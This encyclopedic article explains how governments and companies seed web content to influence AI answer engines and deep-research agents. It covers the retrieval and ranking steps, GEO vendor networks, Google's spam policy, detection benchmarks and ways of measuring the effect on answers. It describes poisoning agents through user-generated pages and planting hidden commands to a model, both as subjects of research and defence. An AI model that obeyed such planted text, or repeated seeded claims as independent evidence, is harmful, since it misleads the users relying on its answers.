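# Coordinated seeding of web content to influence AI search and answer engines

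## How AI answer engines use web pages

Coordinated seeding means deliberately placing content on the web, usually in many places, to change what AI systems answer. Governments do it to spread propaganda, and companies do it to sell products. Their targets are answer engines, AI systems that reply to a question in their own words, usually after searching the web. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's results). An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, and the user opens some of them and compares what they contain. An answer engine does the comparing for the user, who may never open a page.

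The software that writes the answer is a large language model (LLM). It takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. During training, the developer runs the model over trillions of words of text and adjusts the parameters a little each time to make the word that actually came next more probable. The parameters end up holding a great deal of factual knowledge but no record of which page a fact came from, so a model working from its parameters alone cannot reliably name its source.

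A web page can get into an answer in two ways. The developer may have included the page in the model's training text months before release. Or the engine may fetch the page while answering, a step called retrieval, and add the page's text to the question as input for the model.

### The training route

Web text used for training is first collected by crawlers, programs that open a page, save its content, follow its links, and repeat this across millions of sites. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and many have also drawn on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of billions of pages. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away with a small text file, but crawlers can ignore it. Requiring a login is a stronger barrier. Reddit now requires one, which Velasco (2026), in *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim*, explains partly as a way to slow down AI crawlers.

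Much of a raw web crawl is junk, so developers strip out menus and adverts and remove duplicates, spam, and pages that score badly on automatic measures of quality. These filters mostly catch low-quality text, so competently written propaganda can pass through them.

Training then takes weeks or months, with more time for testing and further training on example conversations. A page published today therefore cannot influence models already on the market through training. Its publisher must wait for a later model and cannot see whether the page passed the filters. Even if it did, the page would be a tiny fraction of the training data. This route still appeals to people who want to change answers because its effects do not depend on a search. Whatever ended up in the parameters can affect any answer the model gives for as long as the model stays in use.

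AI answer engines can draw on their training even when they search the web. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by giving it web extracts for questions such as which SUVs to buy and asking for a ranking. On average, 16 percent of the names in the rankings appeared in none of the extracts. Toyota and Honda almost always had support in the extracts, while Cadillac and Infiniti were often ranked without any. The model had added the unsupported names from its training. Newer models may rely on their training more or less than GPT-4o did.

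### One question through the retrieval route

Suppose a user asks which heat pump works best in a cold climate, and a small company has just published a page on that subject. Several things must happen before the page can affect the answer.

An answer engine can use a page published after its model was trained only if it searches the web, and many questions do not trigger a search. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT at OpenAI, named people, places, finance and health as subjects on which ChatGPT searches the web for current information. Fry does not count requests to define a term or give simple instructions as search, according to a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026). Engines also differ in when they search. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic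 model, returned no links for most of their informational and shopping questions, even with web access switched on, until they explicitly told it to search.

If the engine searches, the model writes the search queries. It may turn the user's sentence into several short ones, perhaps one for reviews, one for laboratory tests at low temperatures and one for prices. This matters more as questions get longer. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that questions in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional searches. The company's page has to match queries that its author never saw and the user probably didn't either.

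The engine sends its queries to a search index, a catalogue of pages that a crawler has already visited, arranged so that a computer can find pages containing given words, or words of similar meaning, in a fraction of a second. Because the engine searches this catalogue rather than the live web, it will miss a page if the crawler has not found it yet, the site owner has blocked crawling, or the index's operator has removed it as spam. The operator is often a different company from the engine's provider. Microsoft's Copilot uses Microsoft's own index, Bing, but OpenAI's search probably also relies largely on Bing, alongside an index that OpenAI built itself, according to 凤凰网, retelling a report in The Verge. Some of OpenAI's queries may also go to Google, though this is speculation.

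The engine then ranks the pages, which removes far more of them than any other step. Providers keep their ranking methods secret, so the clearest evidence comes from a replica. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete answer engine from standard published parts and ran it over 171,003 real web pages. It ranks pages in two passes.

The first pass is quick and crude. It uses a formula called BM25, which scores a text by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. Kim and colleagues apply the formula separately to a page's title, its headings, the short description it supplies for search results, its machine-readable labels, and each passage of its main text. Each field produces its own ranking. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(κ + r) across these rankings, where r is its rank in each and κ is a fixed number.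 This method favours pages that do fairly well in every field over pages that excel in one. With κ at 60, a common choice, a passage ranked tenth on both its title and its text scores 2/70, or about 0.029, and beats one ranked first on its title and fiftieth on its text, which scores 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.025.

Only the top passages go on to the second pass, where a slower model processes the query and one passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is. The best of these go to the language model, which writes the answer and adds links. In symbols, the answer is G(q, F(q, R(q, D))), where q is the query, D is the whole collection of pages, R is the first pass, F is the second, and G is the writing. The model that writes the answer therefore never receives a page that R or F filtered out. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the main text of pages to appeal to the writing model, the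 first pass often filtered out the rewritten pages before they reached it.

Commercial engines are surely more elaborate than the replica. Many also match by meaning, for instance, whereas BM25 matches only words. But any engine that searches billions of pages needs a first filter that takes little compute, and it considers only the pages that pass.

The index usually returns a list of links, each with a short extract from the page called a snippet. The engine bases some answers on snippets alone. For others, it opens a few of the pages and reads all or part of their text. It may fail to read the heat pump page for reasons such as a slow server, a paywall, or a layout that only displays properly in a browser. If the page is long, the engine may keep only certain passages, which may not include the company's central claim.

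Finally, the model writes an answer using some of the retrieved material. It may repeat a page's claim with or without a link to the page, or link to the page beside a sentence that draws little from it. To an outside observer, a link is therefore evidence that the engine retrieved the page, but weaker evidence that the page influenced the answer.

This selection produces a set of sources quite unlike a page of Google results. Chen and colleagues put 1,000 questions of the "best smartphones" type to four engines and compared the sites they cited with Google's top ten. The overlap, measured as the number of sites in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 4.0 percent for GPT-4o, 11.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2 percent for Perplexity. This measure makes the overlap look smaller than it is, since two lists of ten sites with two in common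 score only 11 percent. Still, even Gemini, which was using Google's own search, mostly cited sites outside Google's top ten for the user's question. A high position in Google is neither necessary for a citation nor enough to guarantee one.

The engines also cited fairly new pages. For consumer electronics, the median age of datable pages was 62 days for Claude's citations and 130 days for Google's results. For cars, the medians ranged from 148 to 217 days across the three engines in this comparison, against 493 for Google. The exact gaps are uncertain because Chen and colleagues could not date every page, and they dated fewer than half of the car pages from either Google or Perplexity. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a page can enter answers within weeks of publication, which is not possible through training.

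### Deep-research agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that the result of one action feeds into the next. A deep-research agent uses this loop to research a task the user sets. It makes a plan, runs dozens of searches or more, opens pages, follows links, and searches again based on what it finds. After some minutes, it produces a report of several pages with references. Google added such an agent to Gemini in December 2024, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025.

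When an agent runs more queries and opens more pages, an outsider's page has more chances to be included, even if it is obscure and a single quick search would have ranked it too low. A page that the agent reads early can also influence what it looks for next. If the page mentions a supposed scandal, the agent may search for the scandal and find more pages from the same publisher. But a longer search also has more chances to turn up a page that contradicts the first.

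### Why the same question gets different answers

Answer engines often give different answers to the same question. The most basic reason is that models normally pick each word partly at random, with likelier words chosen more often. One different word early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. In an engine with search, this randomness also affects the queries, so two runs can retrieve different pages. Answers also vary because the index changes from hour to hour, providers update their models without much notice, and many engines take account of the user's location or earlier conversations.

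The order of the retrieved pages also affects the answer. Chen and colleagues held GPT-4o's settings as steady as they could, gave it the same extracts in shuffled order, and measured how far each name moved in the resulting ranking. Well-known brands moved 2.30 places on average, while names in niche subjects, such as family law firms in Toronto, moved 4.15. The researchers describe the first figure as stable, which seems generous, given that randomly reshuffling a ten-name list moves each name 3.3 places on average. The difference between the two figures is more informative. The retrieved text and its order had more influence where the model had learned little in training. Niche names also moved further in a second test, in which the researchers swapped two names throughout the extracts. They moved 4.63 places, compared with 2.60 for well-known names.

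Because answers vary in this way, a single answer is poor evidence of what an engine usually says. If a false claim appears in one answer out of five, someone who asks three times has about an even chance of never seeing it. Someone who sees it once may conclude that the engine always gives that answer.

### How many people use answer engines

The largest figures come from the providers. Schwartz reports that OpenAI's Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, and that its "search-like queries" amounted to roughly a fifth of Google's volume. Fry did not say where the Google figure came from, so the fraction is best treated as rough. Google's chief executive, Pichai, said in his published remarks, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), that the company's AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July. The separate Gemini app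 passed the same mark by October, up from 650 million a year before, as Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people use more than one of these services, so the figures cannot be added together.

Use is also spreading across providers. Comscore, a measurement company whose figures Rijo cites, estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50 percent of American prompts to seven AI assistants, down from 70 percent in January, and Gemini received 30 percent. Comscore gave no margins of error. If the estimate is about right, a campaign that changed only ChatGPT's answers would miss half of those prompts.

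In February 2026, 60 percent of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, as did 72 percent of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. The summaries reach more people than chatbots do, probably partly because people don't have to seek them out. Good Morning America reported from the same Pew research that 49 percent of adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. About four in ten adults used chatbots to look for information. Thirteen percent used them to get news, according to the Pew text reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent, according to the University of Oxford's summary.

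## What counts as coordinated seeding

Because almost any public web page can end up in an AI answer, content counts as coordinated seeding only if it meets four conditions. Someone must place it deliberately, follow a plan that usually covers many pages, accounts or dates, intend to change what AI systems answer, and put it where more than one AI system could pick it up. The publisher may have other aims too and need not hide. The content need not be false, and the attempt need not succeed.

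Coordinated seeding is a planned effort to influence AI systems through web content. Ordinary publishing, such as a newspaper's report of a flood, does not count because it is aimed at readers, even if chatbots repeat it. A false rumour that people pass on because they believe it does not count because nobody planned its spread. An employee who slips false entries into the private files behind an airline's customer-service bot is deliberately targeting an AI system, but this does not count either, because those files can affect only that bot.

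Search engine optimization (SEO), the work of getting pages to rank higher in search results, is harder to tell apart from seeding, because answer engines usually find pages through a search index. In a guide for site owners, Google says that its AI search features rely on its core ranking systems and that ordinary SEO still helps. The same edit can therefore serve both purposes, and the difference is the publisher's aim. A shop that edits its pages to get more clicks from search results is doing SEO, while one that edits them so that chatbots will recommend it is doing generative engine optimization (GEO), the trade's name for altering web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it more often. GEO becomes coordinated seeding when someone carries it out according to a plan, usually in many places.

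### A campaign that meets every condition

In China, GEO vendors write promotional articles for paying clients and post them on platforms open to the public. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation. They ordered two articles about a company they had invented, noted which accounts published them, and searched for the other products those accounts promoted to find more accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion. The number of articles is an estimate because, apart from the two they bought, the researchers inferred payment, mostly from the wording of titles. When a person checked 153 articles, the labels agreed in 89 percent of cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

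There is strong evidence that the posting was planned. For each client, Tang and colleagues measured how often, when one account posted about the client, another did so in the same week. They then shifted each account's weeks along the calendar at random and measured again to estimate the overlap expected by chance. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median client's overlap was 61.5 percent, compared with 29.4 percent by chance. Same-day posting was one of the signs they had used to admit accounts to the network, so they repeated the test without the accounts admitted on that sign alone. The overlap still exceeded chance for 101 of 174 clients. Fixed pairs of accounts also copied headlines from one platform to another, typically within about half an hour.

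Showing that machines were the target is harder. The best evidence is what the publisher tells its customers or staff. Chinese vendors, for example, openly advertise posting on a dozen platforms as a way to get AI assistants to recommend a brand. Text that only a machine will read, such as an invisible instruction to the model, is nearly as strong. A lack of human readers also supports the claim. The network's median account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets in the sample. But an article on an account without followers may still be meant for people who find it through a search engine. And on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu, the network's median account had thousands of followers.

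Changes in the articles are weaker evidence. Product rankings and similar buying advice rose from 16 percent of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. But such lists have long been common in ordinary search marketing, and fewer than 1 percent of the network's 2026 titles mentioned an AI assistant. A campaign for a bicycle brand is more suggestive. In the first days of September 2026, the accounts promoting it largely stopped publishing rankings. In many of their new articles, they called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. Chinese regulators published a bulletin naming malicious GEO marketing at about the same time, but Tang and colleagues could not link it to the change.

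The articles could also reach several systems. Baidu's own assistant, Wenxin, took 27 percent of its citations from Baijiahao, while the eight other assistants tested took almost none. An article that appeared only on Baijiahao would be a borderline case. But copies on news portals and other sites extended the reach of the network's articles, and every assistant except ChatGPT cited at least one page that matched the network by author or title.

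### Hard cases

A state news agency publishes its articles according to a plan, and crawlers from many companies can read them. If the agency writes for people, this isn't seeding, even if AI developers later train models on the articles, as they have with Chinese state media. Any influence on the models, however large, is then a by-product. Evidence about the audience could change this judgement. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, of writing for machines partly because so few people visit the sites.

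A firm that publishes a list of the best accounting software, with its own product on top, has placed the content deliberately. But companies wrote such lists to attract search traffic long before chatbots existed, so one list on the firm's own site is not evidence of a wider plan or an interest in AI. If the firm also pays other sites to run similar lists and tracks whether chatbots name it, it meets all four conditions.

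The company would meet these criteria even if the lists didn't help it, which is quite possible. Lily Ray, a search consultant, tested 100 queries about business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a list in which a company ranked itself first, 83 percent did not recommend that company, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, since consultancies like Ray's sell help to sites that Google has penalized.

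A single false page usually doesn't count as seeding because its author didn't have AI systems in mind. A page aimed at them, such as the false one a BBC reporter put up to test chatbots, is seeding in its most minimal form. It is deliberate and open to every crawler, but it takes little planning and no coordination.

In the last case, a company finds chatbots giving the wrong date for a product recall and publishes corrections on its own site, in press releases and in trade directories. This meets every condition, so coordinated seeding is not wrong in itself, and whether a campaign is manipulative has to be judged separately. Only reporting the mistake to one provider through a feedback form would not count, because it would place nothing on the web and could change only that provider's answers.

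### Where optimization becomes manipulation

A test based on falsehood would miss much promotion, because "best" is a judgement and a page can mislead by choosing which true facts to include. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nonetheless draw the line roughly there in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They write that honest and malicious publishers both want exposure, but malicious ones will invent statistics or endorsements, or plant commands for the model, to get it. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) sets a similar limit for its GEO tool, with instructions that forbid the rewriting model from using invented quotations, fabricated sources or unverifiable numbers.

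Defining coordinated seeding by whether speakers hide who they are covers some cases that a definition based on false claims misses. Many accounts in the Chinese network used names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, and they mixed reposted news with their promotions. A model that treats ten such accounts as ten independent reviewers will give their claim too much weight, even if the claim is true. But whistleblowers and others have good reasons to hide their names, and a state broadcaster can mislead people while using its real name.

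Undisclosed payment is easier to write into law. China requires advertising to be recognizable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabeled online promotion. American consumer-protection rules also require labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues argue that answer engines undermine these rules. When an engine retrieves promotion as evidence, the user receives it as advice in the model's words, and any label on the original page may be lost.

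Wen and colleagues propose labeling an AI answer when one of its sources has a commercial tie. To limit false alarms, only unambiguous signs would trigger the label, such as code that marks a link as sponsored, a tracking tag for sales commissions, or machine-readable information about funding. Providers would tune the system on pages whose status is known and run experiments on how users understand the labels. The authors consider the objection that any yes-or-no label will either miss some promotion or flag some innocent pages, and that a label can make people distrust accurate information. They reply that these problems justify labeling narrowly but don't justify leaving commercial influence hidden.

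That reply is fair, but a bigger weakness of the proposal is that publishers add most of these signs themselves, so the labels would miss those who hide a payment. Wen and colleagues warn that hidden promotion can outperform open advertising, and they want providers to demote sources that practise it, but the page itself may not contain the evidence providers would need. Rules on payment also do little about a government that publishes its own propaganda.

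Accurate pages ought to change answers, so a page's effect on the answer is not enough to classify it as seeding, although that test would avoid questions of motive. Effects are also hard to attribute to a campaign. Among 14 clients of the Chinese network, Tang and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of articles published for a client and how often assistants named it.

### Google's spam policy

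Google defines spam in Google Search mainly by purpose, as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. One of its examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". On 15 May 2026, Google said that its policies cover AI responses and presented this as a clarification of existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from results. The policies do not apply to other companies' answer engines.

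Google's rule on "scaled content abuse" bars publishers from generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether people or machines write them. In its guide on AI search, Google applies the rule to publishers who make a separate page for every way of phrasing a question, if they do so primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Making the same pages to help readers would presumably be allowed, so Google has to infer the publisher's purpose.

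Google explains how it identifies one related practice, in which outsiders place content on a respected site to benefit from that site's ranking. Its reviewers consider whether the content matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who appears to have written it, and whether copies exist elsewhere. Google treats none of these signs as decisive.

Google also prohibits invisible text meant for search engines, pages that show crawlers something different from what people see, and groups of sites built to hide how much content someone is mass-producing. It allows paid links if the publisher marks them in the page's code. Its payment rules mostly cover links, because links help a page rank in ordinary search, but a paid mention without a link can still influence an AI answer. In its guide, Google calls "inauthentic mentions" less helpful than they might seem. This is advice rather than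 a ban, though Google's broad definition of spam would probably let it act against them.

### How researchers label pages

Researchers who build detectors disagree about which pages to call manipulative. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that decision by labeling pages only by whether they have undergone GEO. An accurate page reworded for clarity therefore gets the same label as one written to make the model prefer a product. The paper's dataset, GEOFlagBench, starts from 400 questions on health, finance, technology and travel. For each question, the researchers took a web page from before October 2022, had an AI model polish a copy, and had a model write a new article from a summary. This gave them 1,200 pages without GEO. They then applied eight families of GEO methods to the human-written and AI-written pages to produce 2,000 optimized versions.

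Even detecting optimized pages is difficult. Chu and colleagues scored detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged pages that were optimized with the share of optimized pages that were flagged. The best existing method, which weighs the words and word pairs on a page, scored 0.880, compared with 0.770 for flagging every page. Its false alarm rate differed by 56 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages, which suggests it was partly detecting AI writing. Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of pages from before and after an edit. It scored 0.944 and reduced the gap to 11 points.

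Chu and colleagues ran this detector on 10,095 live pages from Google and Gemini search results, and it flagged 898, or 8.9 percent. They call the figure an estimate because they cannot be certain whether a live page has undergone GEO. If the detector wrongly flags even 5 percent of ordinary pages, about half of the 898 would be false alarms.

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) count a page optimized with GEO methods as an attack only if it adds a false claim. For each of 247 questions, they had an AI model use these methods to rewrite one of five source pages twice, once keeping the original facts and once adding a false claim. They treat blocking the accurate version as a filter error. Three language models working from sources that included the false version had an average attack score of 55.7 percent, with a hedged repetition of the claim counting as half. General-purpose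 safety tools lowered this score by at most 3.2 percentage points because the pages contained no abusive content for them to detect. A small detector that Zheng and colleagues trained to distinguish the false versions from accurate pages lowered it by 26.5 points.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, call pages attacks even when all their facts are accurate. They argue that manipulation works by the same mechanism as optimization but differs in intent. In each test, they used one of seven GEO methods to rewrite one of ten pages without changing its facts. A ranking model then chose five of the ten pages, and a language model wrote an answer from them. They counted the attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, which happened in 50.32 percent of tests on average across five language models. Some of those answers might have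 used the page even if it hadn't been rewritten, so this figure doesn't measure the gain from rewriting.

The defence has two parts. The first adjusts the ranking model using examples in which an ordinary page should rank above a rewritten one. If p is the probability that the original ranking model gives a page and p′ is the probability after adjustment, training pushes log(p′/p) higher for ordinary pages than for rewritten ones. A further training term keeps this change similar for two ordinary pages, to preserve their relative order. In the second part, another model writes advice for the answering model on which sources to use, based on earlier successes and failures.

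Together, these steps cut attack success to 6.20 percent. Answers used 94.12 percent as much ordinary material as they did when no rewritten page was present, compared with 87.80 percent without the defence. A filter for statistically unusual text had almost no effect, leaving attack success at 50.03 percent.

The defence works well against rewritten pages, but it has no information about the intent that is supposed to make them malicious. If a clinic used the same methods to make accurate advice easier to cite, the system would probably demote its page too. Zheng and colleagues would count that as a false alarm, while Li and colleagues would count it as a successful defence.

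### The objection that no test works cleanly

The disagreement supports a wider objection, that persuasive and deceptive pages use the same means and no test can separate them cleanly. Statistics, citations and a confident tone make a page more likely to appear in an answer, and good pages have them too, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) accepts that helpful and hostile edits work through the same channel, but proposes four requirements for a legitimate edit. Its facts and qualifications must remain true. Its statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. It must not contain hidden commands to the model. It must disclose any commercial intent and represent competitors without invented criticism. Li and colleagues cite Martinez for their claim about intent, but these requirements mostly concern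 what the publisher did, which outsiders can sometimes check.

The company that corrects a recall date meets the requirements if its corrections are true and carry its name. The Chinese network fails the disclosure requirement. The list of accounting software is harder to classify. Suppose its author ranks products by the number of banks they connect to because its own product connects to the most. Even if every figure is accurate and the author is named at the top of the page, some readers would call this deception, while others would call it ordinary advertising.

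Despite such borderline cases, invented reviews, invisible commands and paid articles disguised as news are manipulation by almost any standard. Enforcement is the harder problem. Martinez warns that a strict filter could penalize small publishers who honestly describe their own products, while a lax one favours whoever can publish the most. Examining the text more closely will not always help. The articles that Tang and colleagues studied read like ordinary ones, but the accounts revealed the network by promoting the same clients at the same times under copied headlines.

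## What it means for seeding to change an answer

A campaign can meet every condition for coordinated seeding without changing a single answer. Finding out whether it did means comparing two frequencies: how often an engine's answers contain the claim now that the seeded content is online, and how often they would contain it if nobody had published that content. The difference is the shift:

shift = P(claim in answer, given seeding) − P(claim in answer, without seeding)

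Both probabilities refer to the same engine, set of questions and period. If an engine repeats a rumour in 20 percent of its answers after a campaign and would have repeated it in 12 percent without the campaign, the shift is 8 percentage points. Researchers cannot observe the second probability, because the campaign did take place. They have to estimate it from a comparison, which many published figures lack.

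### Why a count of false answers does not measure the shift

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims carried by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered out the network's sites. Some of those answers might have been just as false without the network. Lawfare says the network had laundered the claims, which suggests that the chatbots could have found at least some of them elsewhere. A model can also repeat a false claim because the question assumes it, and models sometimes make things up.

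In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT about 23 of their invented or obscure test subjects before publishing any pages about them. Three answers already contained unsupported claims. If the researchers had asked only after publishing, they might have attributed those claims to their own pages.

A comparison can even reverse a result. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a small language model answer questions from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into one of the passages and asked again. In one version of the test, they chose passages that the model was already citing, so the citation rate without the copied words was 100 percent. Adding the words lowered it to between 79 and 90 percent, a drop of 10 to 21 points. Without the comparison, a rate of 79 to 90 percent would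 look like a large increase.

Even without a comparison, the share of answers that repeat a claim after seeding limits how much seeding can have raised that share, so a low count narrows the possible effect more than a high one. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5 percent of the responses repeated disinformation. Sampling error aside, seeding cannot have raised the average rate of disinformation in answers to those questions by more than 5 percentage points. NewsGuard's figure is compatible with any increase from zero to a third.

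### The chain from publication to belief

Seeded content can fail at several points. After someone publishes it, a search index must store it and an engine must retrieve it. The answer may then cite the page by linking to it, repeat its claim with or without a caveat, or endorse the claim by presenting it as true. The user may then believe the claim. Each of these outcomes has its own rate, and seeding can change each rate by a different amount, but studies often report one outcome as if it represented the others.

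Many pages never appear in an answer. Guerra and colleagues put 15 of their pages on new sites without submitting them to a search engine, and none appeared in any of 135 answers. Pages that are retrieved may still not be cited. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's search logs for difficult research questions, they counted 229 cited pages and 9,358 that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited.

The gap between how often engines cite seeded articles and how often they repeat their content varies a great deal, so one rate can't be calculated from the other. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles containing distinctive phrases and figures that would show whether an answer had used them. Over a week, ten engines cited the articles in 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers but repeated the distinctive details in only 7.5 percent. In a second experiment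 with ten other invented topics, the rates were 32.4 and 28.8 percent.

Five of the 504 answers in Guerra and colleagues' main experiment repeated a page without linking to it. Conversely, in another version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model moved its citation for 52 of 371 statements to an irrelevant passage just because that passage now contained four of the model's own words.

An answer can repeat seeded content without endorsing it. Of the 149 answers in which Guerra and colleagues found their content cited or used, 40 carried a warning or expressed doubt. Whether users believe the content is the most important outcome and the one researchers know least about. Neither Guerra's nor Liu's team tested whether answers persuaded anyone, and Martinez found that very few of the studies in the survey observed what users did after reading an answer.

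### Exposure and mention

For content that works through retrieval, it helps to split the chain at the point where the seeded text reaches the model. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, call this exposure and write:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

One study simulated adding a short recommendation of an invented product or service to a public page that Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, often retrieved. The altered text reached the agent in 60.6 percent of runs, and the report named the invented entity in 50.6 percent of those, or about 31 percent of all runs. In a second test, on 460 questions about supplements, the altered text reached the agent in only 21.5 percent of runs. The report named the invented supplement in 46.5 percent of those, or 10 percent of all runs. Giving only the rate for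 runs where the text reached the agent, which was about half in both tests, would hide a threefold difference in how often reports named the invented entity.

The formula works here because an agent has no other way to learn the name of something the researchers made up. For a real brand or a rumour already in circulation, mentions without exposure have to be added:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention | no exposure)

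The second term can be large. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) tracked how often GPT named companies. Where GPT had usually named a company in the past, it did so in 82.0 percent of answers when the company's own site was among the sources and in 32.0 percent when it was not. If the site were among the sources half the time, GPT would name the company in 57 percent of answers. Only 25 of those 57 percentage points would be due to the site, assuming the searches that found it were otherwise like those that did not.

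Exposure depends on whether the engine searches at all. Martinez therefore breaks the probability of a citation into three factors: that the engine searches, that the search finds the page, and that the answer cites the page once found. In one study in the survey, ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8 percent of runs. Discarding those runs would more than double every citation rate.

### A worked example

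In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks an engine 100 questions about a claim that a campaign has seeded, and 31 of the answers contain it. The researcher also asks 100 questions about a similar false claim that nobody has seeded, and 4 answers contain that one. The estimated shift is 31 − 4 = 27 percentage points.

Chance alone would make this estimate vary from one attempt to the next. If all the answers are independent, its standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100), or about 5 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 17 to 37 points.

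Now suppose that each set of 100 answers came from 10 questions asked 10 times each. Answers to the same question tend to agree, so repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error grows by the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3, and the interval widens to about 4 to 50 points, so the campaign may have had a huge effect or hardly any. With so few questions, even this interval is probably a little too narrow.

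Repeating the same questions more times would barely help. Asking the same 10 questions 100 times each would produce 1,000 answers, but they would carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones, compared with 18 before. Asking 100 different questions once each would give 100 independent answers.

A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. Guerra and colleagues estimated 0.37 for answers about the same subject, after allowing for differences such as where they had published the page. Khan and Bhuyan account for this correlation by drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, when they calculate intervals. A badly chosen comparison claim can still shift the whole interval away from the true value.

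### Choices that move the reported rate

Two studies of the same engine can report very different rates, partly because they word their questions differently. In a study of 112 startups that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT recognized 99.4 percent of the products when a question named them, but brought them up in only 3.32 percent of answers to general questions. Guerra and colleagues used the seeded term or premise in their questions because they were studying people who had already come across it, so their rates do not apply to someone who asks about the general subject in ordinary words. When they added more of a page's vocabulary to the questions, the number of subjects on which ChatGPT showed their content rose from 16 to 22 out of 56.

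Researchers also tend to pick obscure subjects, because an invented term makes it easy to trace an answer back to a page. But pages on such subjects face little or no competition from other pages. Liu and colleagues found that, from the day an engine first cited their articles, it cited them in 62.9 percent of answers about an invented concept, but in 18.8 percent of answers to an already widely discussed question of opinion.

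Results can also depend on how researchers reach an engine. Consumers use a website or app, while many researchers send questions through a developer interface (API), which may search under different settings. Guerra and colleagues used the API for Gemini and Perplexity after checking that it matched the consumer version. ChatGPT's API did not match, so they used the website. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, rather than forcing a search, because they assumed that ordinary users leave the settings alone (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025).

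Repeated runs allow several accurate summaries of the same data, and "the engine repeated it within a week" sounds far stronger than a rate of 10 percent a day. Liu and colleagues report that eight of ten engines cited their invented concept within seven days. Across all three topics in that experiment, the engines cited the articles 176 times, or in 17.5 percent of all answers, but in 46.9 percent of the answers given after an engine's first citation on a topic.

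The measured success rate also depends on how a study counts answers that repeat a claim but call it unconfirmed. Guerra and colleagues' headline rate of 31 percent includes such answers in full, along with a few that only listed the page as a source. The rate would be 21.6 percent if only answers without a caveat counted, and 25.6 percent if answers with a caveat got half credit, which is similar to how Zheng and colleagues scored their filter tests.

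### Designs that can identify a shift

Experiments with planted test pages measure the whole process, from publication to a commercial engine's answer. If the researchers invent a claim and confirm beforehand that no engine can answer questions about it, the rate at which engines repeat the claim without seeding is close to zero, so the rate observed after seeding is roughly the change that seeding caused. Liu and colleagues required that fewer than 5 percent of their ten engines, in practice none, give a substantive answer about an invented topic before publication. Results for invented claims are weak evidence of how seeding affects answers about a rumour that is already widely discussed online.

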